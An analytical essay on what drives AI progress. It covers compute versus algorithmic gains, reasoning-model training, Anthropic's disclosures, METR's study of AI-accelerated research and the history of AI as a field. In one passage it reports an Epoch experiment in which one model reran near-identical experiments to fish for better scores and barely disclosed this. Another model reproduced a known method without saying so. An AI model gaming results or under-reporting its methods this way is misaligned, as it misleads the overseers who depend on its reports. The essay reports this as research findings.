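Company insiders may count some gains twice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. The sceptical essay imagines a company that runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed. It buys more chips, and the figure drops to 40% because the larger number is harder to coordinate, until its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but multiplying that by the growth in compute would count some of the chips'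 output twice.

The experiments on pretraining fit rates of 2- to 3-fold a year better than rates of 10-fold or more. But they leave out post-training, including the methods that taught models to reason at length, and cover little of the recent work on data. According to the newsletter post, capabilities continued to improve over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent gains can't easily explain this, because they appear only when compute grows, and the author thinks better data is a more likely cause.

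## Frontier laboratories since 2024: training runs, experiments and automated research

In 2024 the leading laboratories found that they could greatly improve a language model after pretraining by having it practise on problems with checkable answers. Models then began to improve faster on most measures. Anthropic, one of these laboratories, attributes most of the recent gains to better algorithms, yet its spending on compute has roughly quadrupled every year since 2023.

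### How reasoning models learn

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text that already exists. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes its own text and a program scores the result. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published a method that works roughly as follows:

1. Give the model a problem with a known answer and have it write several attempts, say eight.
2. Score each attempt 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
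3. Subtract the average score of all eight from each score.
4. Adjust the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the attempts with positive results, and less likely to write those with negative ones.

If two of a model's eight attempts at a problem are right, the average score is 0.25, and subtracting it gives each right attempt 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy. With enough training, models learn to work through a problem in many steps and to go back and correct mistakes, because attempts that do this succeed more often. OpenAI released the first widely known "reasoning model", o1-preview, in September 2024. Reasoning models use more compute to answer a question because they write so much before giving the answer.

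The method works only if pretraining has already made the model fairly good. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will fail all eight attempts 99% of the time. When all eight fail, every result is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves the problem 30% of the time will fail all eight only 6% of the time. Reinforcement learning also takes compute to generate the attempts, and people or programs have to build the "environments" in which models practise. The algorithm is new, but much of its benefit depends on compute and on a new kind of data.

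### The acceleration of 2024

Individual benchmarks soon become too easy to track progress for long, so Epoch AI combines many of them in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which estimates an ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

With a slope of 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a model two units above it should score 88%. Fitting all the results together puts models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

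Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. To check whether the change was real, its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and tested how well each predicted later ones. Progress had accelerated on three of four measures: the index, a set of mathematics tests, and the length of software tasks that models can complete. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models jumped suddenly in ability at first, then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

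These trends do not show how much of the acceleration came from the new training method and how much from the extra compute that models use to answer each question, because both arrived within a few months of each other. The choice of tests may also explain part of the acceleration. All three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where laboratories have concentrated their efforts and a program can easily check the answers. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to rule out an acceleration.

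The timing is also weak evidence against reasoning models as the main cause. They cannot explain any gains that came before them, and the estimated change in April 2024 came five months before o1-preview, though that estimate is imprecise.

### Kaplan's disclosures

Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss is a model's prediction error before reinforcement learning, and laboratories usually keep it secret. The figures below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Jiqizhixin). Capability is the score on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

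| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so its losses are not comparable with Anthropic's. Within each company, capability rose substantially while pretraining loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was much less capable. Better pretraining therefore cannot explain the gains from GPT-4o to o3 or across the three Claude models. The table does not show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from compute spent on each answer.

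Kaplan chose these examples to respond to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan wanted to show that loss alone would be a poor limit. Anthropic's later models fit his argument less well, because their pretraining was clearly improving too. From Fable 5 in June 2026 to an unreleased model in November, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 while capability rose from 169.9 to 186.3.

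Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish had confirmed that these figures include compute used for reinforcement learning.

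Our World in Data's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is more than nine times that ceiling. None of the seven models with the highest public estimates comes from Anthropic, yet its Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 on Epoch AI's index in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). This is weaker evidence than it looks that methods now matter more than the size of a training run. The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10^26.

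Anthropic says that outsiders have usually overestimated its training compute. If so, they have underestimated its efficiency. An analyst who assumed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for a model that took 10^26 would underestimate the efficiency of its training methods by a factor of three. Such errors would affect estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress only if that factor changed over time.

Anthropic has several interests in this debate. It competes with OpenAI, whose proposed measure it was criticising, and it was preparing to sell shares to investors, who would like to hear that it needs less compute than its rivals. It also wants laws to cover large developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, whereas California and New York set the threshold at 10^26. The lower threshold would regulate more of its competitors but also cover Anthropic's own smaller models, so the proposal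 is not purely self-serving. The compute figures are harder to judge because Anthropic has not published them for each model.

### Research compute

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This is compatible with his view of algorithms, because laboratories use compute to find better ones.

Suppose one idea in 50 works, each successful idea makes training 20% more efficient, and a small experiment uses a thousandth as much compute as a full training run. A laboratory with enough research compute for 1,000 experiments would find about 20 improvements. If their effects multiplied, training would become about 38 times as efficient (1.2^20). A laboratory with enough for only 100 experiments would find about two improvements, making training 1.44 times as efficient. Real improvements often overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found, so the true difference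 would be smaller. If both laboratories used the same amount of compute for their final runs, somebody who counted only those runs would credit the whole difference to algorithms.

A single training run can be a small share of Anthropic's compute spending. A run at Kaplan's ceiling of 10^26 operations would take 69 million hours on an Nvidia H100 chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak. At a rent of $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The run would therefore take up about 1.4% of that quarter's spending. The rest includes the cost of serving customers, so it is not all research compute.

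A test of the hardware explanation now has to count the compute used for experiments as well as for the final training run. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the winning run's compute was a reasonable guide to what the team needed, although Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained many earlier versions. For a frontier laboratory in 2026, the final run can be a tiny part of the total compute.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

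Language models now do part of the work of AI research, including writing code, starting training runs and analysing results. The non-profit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much this had sped up work at Anthropic. It examined staffing, training compute and performance data for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

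They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4-fold when it included models from other laboratories. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the publicly released models alone could suggest a single jump with the Mythos model in April 2026. The unreleased models make a steady acceleration look more likely, but outsiders cannot test them.

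They cannot check much of METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including one that was unwelcome to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

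If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more training compute. If the two previously contributed equally and training compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. Cotra makes a more modest allowance and uses a two- to threefold increase in algorithmic progress.

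Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiment compute matter equally, so if experiment compute is unchanged, the pace of algorithmic progress grows only with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly tenfold because improvements get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speed-up at about twelvefold, but such impressions are weak evidence.

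### Tadepalli's reply

Karthik Tadepalli objected that METR had ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not research compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) used a formula from a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI doubles the amount of research labour. If research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2. Without more compute, AI would have to multiply labour by 3.5 to double the pace of progress.

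Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to increase both labour and research compute. When AI makes it quick to write the code for an experiment, researchers have more experiments worth running, so extra compute becomes more valuable. Under the formula, if the price of compute stays the same, the best response to a K-fold increase in labour is a K-fold increase in research compute. On a logarithmic scale, labour then gets 55% of the credit and compute 45%. Applying labour's 55% share to the 80% that METR attributed to AI reduces AI's share to 44%.

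The result depends on how much research compute actually grew. The table applies the formula to three possible growth figures and in each case leaves the other 20% of the acceleration unexplained.

| If AI multiplies labour by K, research compute grows by | Credit to AI | Credit to research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0% |
| √K | 57% | 23% |
| K | 44% | 36% |

A shortage of chips could easily produce the middle row. Anthropic would have to pay more for additional compute, or take it from training runs and paying customers. The exponents are also assumed, and keeping them fixed means that more labour can always make up for a lack of compute, though at a worsening rate. But a researcher who has run out of chips may gain nothing from another hundred ideas.

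High spending on research compute supports Tadepalli only if that compute grew faster than before, because METR measured an acceleration. Anthropic's total spending was already growing quickly in the earlier period, and growth at the same pace would only have sustained the old rate of progress. The staff estimate also fits badly with the bottom row. If AI had multiplied labour by 12 and research compute had kept up, software progress would have become 12 times as fast, far more than METR found. Either employees exaggerate how much AI helps them, or compute has lagged well behind labour.

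Even with perfect figures, part of the disagreement would remain. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made it useful, one analyst could credit the extra progress to AI and another to compute, since both were necessary, as the new solvers and new computer were in the SAT experiment. The distinction matters more for policy than for history. If research compute accounts for much of the progress, a government could slow progress by limiting that compute. Tadepalli draws this conclusion himself.

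### Can models invent a training method?

Speeding up human researchers is easier than replacing them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether models could make a discovery on their own. The researchers chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access.

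Neither model's method came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%, and Sol seems to have got that far by copying methods it already knew. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

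Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, so it was hard to carry out a good idea as well as to come up with one.

The test covered only one invention, and 3,000 GPU-hours is little compute for a frontier laboratory. The result does not contradict METR's estimate, because an assistant that cannot invent SDPO could still save an engineer days of work on each experiment. But it is evidence against treating AI labour as a complete substitute for human labour in Tadepalli's formula. If people have to choose the ideas and check every result, they will become the bottleneck as the rest of the work gets faster.

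### If compute stopped growing

Some researchers expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without any more chips. Whether this could happen depends partly on r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes models in which progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, accepts that scale-dependent improvements, whose benefit grows with compute, make past values of r look too high, because laboratories found them while their training runs were growing.

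He thinks the error is small and uses invented numbers to show why. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, so efficiency appears to have improved 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the larger budget, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods and 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

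On a logarithmic scale, the correction lowers the rate of progress by about 24%. An r of 2 would fall to 1.5, still well above the threshold, but an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9. If r is close to 1, a small error could therefore change whether it exceeds the threshold. Davidson's argument also relies on his guess that companies compare each model with a recent predecessor. The comparison with LSTMs, which accounted for most of Gundlach and colleagues' scale-dependent gains, covered a much larger increase in compute. Davidson asks companies to publish the results of the second calculation, which would settle much of the disagreement.

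Fixed compute would also limit experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, ten times as much research labour with the same research compute makes progress only 3.5 times as fast.

### Chinese laboratories under export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, which provides a rough test of what skilled researchers can achieve with less compute. DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that scored 139 on the Epoch index. OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 135 four months earlier, and the full o1 142 in December 2024.

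DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1, gives a training cost of $5.576 million. This covers 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Nvidia had designed the H800, which has slower connections, to comply with the first export rules. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens of text took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24, operations, which is about a thirtieth of Kaplan's ceiling.

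DeepSeek said that its $5.6 million figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the cost of owning the chips. Many commentators still took it as the cost of building a frontier model. It is good evidence that the final run was efficient, but not that DeepSeek needed little compute to find its methods. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

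The gap then seems to have grown. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese score on the index was 145, slightly below the 147 that OpenAI's o3 had reached more than eight months earlier, in April, though the margins of error overlap. The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese. In a more recent comparison, limited to cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier.

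China's disadvantage in chips is much larger than this delay suggests. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a sevenfold difference. New capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a sevenfold difference equals a little over two years of growth. If models depended only on national computing power, Chinese laboratories would be about two years behind.

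Chip counts by country are an imperfect guide to what each laboratory has. American chips also serve customers around the world. Chinese companies can rent computers abroad, and some obtain chips illegally. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers sent $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

Efficient methods and distillation each close part of the remaining gap. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but it published no figure for how much this had helped. A laboratory that trains on a rival's outputs benefits from the rival's research compute without paying for it. Distillation is much less useful for getting ahead, because somebody has to build the stronger model first. The Chinese record therefore suggests that good methods and access to other people's results can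 make up for most of a large shortage of chips, although Chinese laboratories have stayed behind.

### Secrecy and concentration

Google published the transformer, but the leading American companies now keep most of their methods secret. They compete on shared tests without sharing their methods, as DARPA's speech contests required entrants to do, so several of them may use research compute to make the same discovery. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish much more, so secrecy is a commercial choice that frontier research does not require.

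The causes of progress at frontier laboratories have also become harder to study. No outsider can tell whether Anthropic outperformed laboratories with larger training runs because it had better algorithms, better data or more research compute. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how it allocates its compute and how much of its research AI performs. Independent evaluators with access to the company's data would check the figures, which would be considerably better than voluntary disclosures by an interested party.

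The cost of compute determines who can take part in frontier research. Two students and their professor won the ImageNet contest with two gaming cards, but no university can spend $10 billion a quarter. Academics can still study small models, but some improvements show little benefit at that scale, so they may reject ideas that would have worked in a large run. A handful of executives can now choose the field's direction, and they can slow it down even without a shortage of chips or ideas. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to Jiqizhixin.

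Frontier laboratories depend on investors and customers, much as the early AI laboratories depended on a few government sponsors. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year on compute. If that rate kept quadrupling every year, it would reach $160 billion after one year and $640 billion after two. Revenue would have to grow at a similar pace, or investors would have to cover the difference. If investors refused, Anthropic could still train a model with 10^26 FLOP for a small fraction of its present budget, but it would have to cut the experiments that make each such run more productive than the last.

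## How historians and AI researchers explain the record

Frontier laboratories keep most of their records secret, but anyone can read the papers, reports and interviews from earlier decades. People who have studied this earlier material still disagree about what caused progress, partly because they use different evidence. AI researchers who write history tend to describe ideas that worked or failed and grants that started or stopped. Professional historians more often ask who paid for the work, which institutions employed the researchers and who decided what counted as AI.

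### Insiders and professional historians

Scientists who write about their own field usually describe its discoveries and leave questions about money to historians. Haigh observes in Communications of the ACM that AI insiders, including Nils Nilsson, Michael Wooldridge and Margaret Boden, instead organise their histories around changes in government funding. Wooldridge also said he would tell the story of AI through its failed ideas.

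The sources historians use can favour certain causes, as two passages on the 1970s illustrate. Wooldridge draws on the theory of computation and writes that "everywhere they looked", from game playing to planning and learning, AI researchers seemed to find problems that were NP-complete or worse. Haigh used the membership records of the Association for Computing Machinery and found that by 1978 "one in every eleven ACM members was in SIGART", its AI group. A historian who reads technical papers will find mathematical obstacles and blame them for slow progress, while one who reads membership lists will find a growing profession and doubt that there was a general decline.

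The two accounts are compatible, since a field can gain members while its main problems remain unsolved. Haigh quotes Wooldridge's passage with approval. But neither source covers how much computing power the researchers had. Moravec collected the speeds of their machines and concluded that slow hardware had held them back. To test his explanation fairly, a historian would also need purchase records, logs of computer use and evidence of experiments abandoned because they took too long.

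Interviews have a similar weakness, because the interviewer may already have a story in mind. Pamela McCorduck interviewed many of the founders for *Machines Who Think*, the first major history of AI. Mirowski (2003), in *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years*, points out that one founder, J. C. Shaw, rejected her framing. Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program, with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. He saw AI as a way to go beyond the limits of operations research, the mathematical planning of military and business operations, and did not associate it with the threatening machines of science fiction. A historian who started from Shaw's answer would look for the causes of AI research in defence and management.

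### Military and managerial patrons

In *The Closed World* (1996), Paul Edwards emphasised the role of defence in AI's development. During the 1960s ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford. In a passage that Haigh quotes, Edwards argues that under ARPA's influence AI became part of an attempt to enclose the United States in "an impenetrable bubble of high technology". He also thought that J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, based his vision of interactive computing on the military's need for command and control.

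Jonnie Penn, a historian at the University of Cambridge, puts more weight on management. His thesis, *Inventing Intelligence* (2020), calls the electronic computer a powerful new tool for control and connects the origins of American AI to systems for controlling society. Simon is a good example. He worked in a business school, and in 1960 he predicted that computers would soon be able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations".

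*An introduction to the history of AI*, which opens an issue of the journal BJHS Themes, places AI in a "Management Age" that began in the 1500s. It also summarises Penn's article *Animo nullius*, which compares AI with colonialism. European colonisers used the doctrine of *terra nullius*, land belonging to no one, to take territory where people already lived. Penn argues that AI researchers similarly treat the mind as unclaimed territory. He considers the division between symbolic AI and neural networks less important than their shared use of mathematics to claim thinking for computers.

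This account may explain why governments and companies wanted AI, but it explains much less about when AI improved. Managers wanted to control work long before 2012, so their wishes cannot explain why image recognition suddenly became more accurate that year.

Haigh has reservations about the military reading. Military agencies supplied about 80% of federal research and development money in the 1950s, so AI was not unusual in depending on them. AI also received little compared with air defence and missile guidance. He prefers to see the founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. Minsky claimed that defence money was less corrupting than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have been. Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, wrote that if AI served the military, it had "a wildly indulgent master".

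Minsky benefited from that money, so his word alone is weak evidence. But the auditors found that ARPA disqualified none of its projects in the 1970 review, which supports the idea that its control was loose. Military funding also cannot explain why one method beat another, because it supported almost every kind of computing. The Navy, for example, paid for both Rosenblatt's perceptron and some of Minsky's early work.

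Patronage determined who could use a computer. Newell and Simon met at RAND, an Air Force-supported research organisation. RAND let them use its JOHNNIAC, one of the first modern computers in the United States, and Shaw managed to fit the Logic Theorist into its tiny memory. Their access owed much more to military sponsorship than to falling computer prices.

### Why learning from data appealed before it worked

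Some researchers wanted machines to learn from examples decades before such machines performed well. In *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning*, Mendon-Plasek (2020) traces this preference to work on pattern recognition in the 1950s. In 1955 Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory described programs that sorted images of the letters A and O. The programs tried different sequences of operations on labelled images and kept those that separated the two letters. They were not given an ideal A to match, because nobody could list every way of writing the letter. Selfridge argued that people learn what is significant from experience, so machines might do the same.

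Learning programs appealed to researchers because they could make useful decisions even if the programmer did not fully understand the problem. In *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* (2023), Mendon-Plasek describes one of those who hoped for more, the British physicist Donald MacKay. MacKay suggested in 1951 that a learning machine could develop prejudices and preferences from its own history, and thought these might help it produce original hypotheses. Mendon-Plasek finds that before the 1980s, researchers in pattern recognition rarely justified learning programs by the percentage of examples they classified correctly. Training and test data varied so much between laboratories that the percentages meant little.

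In the late 1960s John Munson's team at the Stanford Research Institute tried to read computer programs that people had printed by hand. Trained on three alphabets from each of 12 people and tested on the writing of four others, the team's system recognised only 80% of the characters. If errors were independent, it would have read a line of ten characters perfectly 11% of the time. Munson hoped to reach 99% accuracy by using the grammar of the programming language to correct mistakes, which would have raised the share of lines read perfectly to 90%.

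Customers showed little interest in learning machines. Most commercial reading machines in 1968 compared each character with stored templates of a few typefaces. That year J. Rabinow, who worked on such machines, wrote that no one had ever asked for one that could program itself, "not even semi-seriously". So neither commercial demand nor good results can explain why people kept working on learning. Their beliefs about knowledge and judgement, which are part of research culture, explain it better.

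Hardware still affected what Selfridge and Dinneen could try. They did much of this research in their lunch hours. They could use a Lincoln Laboratory computer partly because the air defence project it supported no longer needed it as much.

The military explanation also fits pattern recognition better than it fits symbolic AI. Mendon-Plasek notes that funding for pattern recognition often came with a specific military problem to solve, whereas ARPA funded university AI laboratories with few conditions. Histories that cover only those laboratories therefore miss the researchers whose work the military directed most closely.

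### Is the hardware explanation technological determinism?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. In its strict form, each invention leads to the next regardless of what people want, and society has to adapt. Professional historians tend to distrust this view because archives record many choices that could have gone another way. The BJHS Themes issue, for example, resists accounts in which technology was bound to take its present form.

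The hardware explanation can sound deterministic. People often talk about Moore's law as if it were a law of nature, and Sutton argues that methods able to use more computation outperform others in the long run. Read strictly, the explanation implies that researchers who preferred other methods could delay this result but not change it.

The best defence of crediting progress in AI to cheaper chips is that AI researchers had to take the price of computing as given. No AI laboratory in 1985 could change the price of a transistor. Someone can accept this explanation without believing that the fall in prices was inevitable, since chips became cheaper because of decisions by engineers, companies and governments.

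The explanation is determinist only if it includes the claim that AI researchers had to use cheap computing the way they did. Moravec's history contradicts that claim, since it describes thirty years in which they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Sutton was trying to persuade researchers to change their methods, which would make little sense if he thought they had no choice.

The defence that prices were an outside condition works well for the graphics cards behind the 2012 ImageNet result, because companies had developed them for gamers. It works less well for the early decades, because the military paid for AI, and military and aerospace projects also helped to start the semiconductor industry. AI researchers influenced computing too. *Conjoined Twins* (2023), the first column in Haigh's series for Communications of the ACM, credits McCarthy with early support for time-sharing,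 which let several people use one expensive computer at once. Haigh thinks this kind of infrastructure was AI's biggest contribution to computing in those years.

The argument that hardware develops independently of AI is weakest today. In June 2024 Nvidia, whose processors run most AI models, became the most valuable company in the world. AI companies are now such important customers that their demand influences which chips manufacturers design and how many they make. Progress in AI therefore helps to cause progress in hardware, and an analyst who treats chip prices as independent of AI will miss this effect.

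Recent historians who write about compute and data usually ask who wanted them and who controls them. Xiaochang Li's *Divination Engines* examines IBM's commercial motives for choosing statistical methods. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025), the last column in Haigh's Communications of the ACM series, treats compute and data mainly as sources of corporate power, since modern AI depends on the cloud computers and data collections of large technology companies. Neither tries to calculate how much compute or data contributed to progress. Gundlach and colleagues do, as do Patel and Han, but their experiments cannot explain why anyone paid for the machines or collected the text.

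Historians can also correct claims about when data became important. In the lecture slides *The History of AI*, Haigh notes that mainstream AI's turn to probability in the 1990s was "not a big data story". Large datasets first became important in language processing, with hidden Markov models. Data therefore doesn't explain the whole move away from written rules, since it doesn't account for Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks.

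### "Artificial intelligence" as a brand

McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. He later wrote that he had wanted to avoid association with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and having to argue with its leading figure, Norbert Wiener. In his lecture *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*, Haigh uses this as evidence that the term worked like a brand from the start, marking a group's territory and helping it sell research projects to sponsors. He says that all academic disciplines are brands in a sense, and does not mean the word as an insult.

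Haigh's main evidence is that the label "AI" often depended on who did the work. In 1968 a team at the Stanford Research Institute published A*, a shortest-route method it had developed for its robot Shakey. The inventors, including Nilsson, became prominent in AI. Edsger Dijkstra had published a closely related method earlier, but he had no connection with AI and nobody called his method AI. Haigh adds that later theorem-proving programs were far more capable than the Logic Theorist but were not called AI.

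From the 1970s to the 1990s, researchers called work on neural networks pattern recognition or machine learning instead of artificial intelligence. Haigh thinks the term "artificial intelligence" returned because people knew it from films and novels, which made predictions of superhuman machines sound more plausible. The table shows part of his comparison between the two eras.

| | 20th-century AI | 21st-century AI |
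|---|---|---|
| Main approach | Symbols and search | Neural networks and statistical prediction |
| Source of knowledge | Rules that people write | Patterns that programs learn from data |
| Main funders | Governments | Investors |
| Main setting | Universities | Companies |
| Hardware | Needs the fastest computers | Needs the fastest computers |

If Haigh is right, a single curve of AI progress joins different research programmes. A line through the Logic Theorist, XCON, AlexNet and GPT-4, for example, would connect systems that proved theorems, configured computers, labelled photographs and wrote text. No common test could place them on one scale, so the slope would depend on how the person drawing the line compared these tasks, and on which programs had been called AI. Even if the line rose along with computing power, that would prove very little about what drove progress.

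The objection does not apply to every curve. Chess ratings and speech recognition errors each track one task over decades, whatever people called the programs. A graph of the compute used to train neural networks also compares similar things, because the perceptron and the transformer both learn by adjusting weights. On his page about the *AI History Project*, Haigh says there has been "very little technical continuity" in what people have called AI. That is true of everything given that label, but less true of neural networks alone. He also acknowledges that from the 1960s to the 1980s AI was an ordinary scientific field, with its own courses, journals and textbooks.

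The hardware row in the table may partly reflect how people defined AI. Haigh writes that AI researchers needed the biggest computers because they chose tasks at the limits of what computers could do. Once programs did a task well, people often stopped regarding it as AI. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as "whatever machines haven't done yet". If AI means only the tasks that are still too hard for machines, it will always seem short of computing power. Experiments that run old and new programs on the same task avoid this problem, which is a good reason to trust them more than general histories of hardware and AI.

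The name "artificial intelligence" may also have contributed to progress by attracting money and people. *Preface to the Issue, "Artificial Intelligence"*, published in the journal Dædalus, argues that without the term there would have been less incentive to create such an enormous research enterprise. It also attributes a tendency to exaggerate to the name. The effect on incentives is plausible, since sponsors are more likely to pay for a thinking machine than for a better search method, but nobody can test what would have happened under another name.

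Part of Haigh's argument has dated quickly. He warned that the label leads customers to expect abilities that language models lack. When he tested ChatGPT on six altered versions of a well-known probability puzzle, it gave bad advice on all six. Those results are weak evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026, but the history of the label does not depend on how good the models are.

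### Countries that the standard histories leave out

Most English-language histories of AI concentrate on a few American and British laboratories. *An introduction to the history of AI* criticizes many early accounts for covering only small, elite Western research communities, and calls for histories that look beyond them. Haigh admits that his own series concentrated on a handful of elite institutions.

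The Soviet Union shows how much the definition of AI could vary. Official philosophy there discouraged strong claims that machines might equal human intelligence. From the 1970s, Dmitry Pospelov and his colleagues instead used "AI" for systems that helped people control complicated processes that were hard to describe mathematically. They wanted "tools to think with" rather than thinking machines. In the United States, similar work was usually called human–computer interaction. An American historian who searched Soviet archives for rivals to the Logic Theorist could easily conclude that the country had fallen behind, when many of its researchers had chosen another goal. But a shortage of hardware might have been a reason for that choice, so a historian would also need to find out what computers they had.

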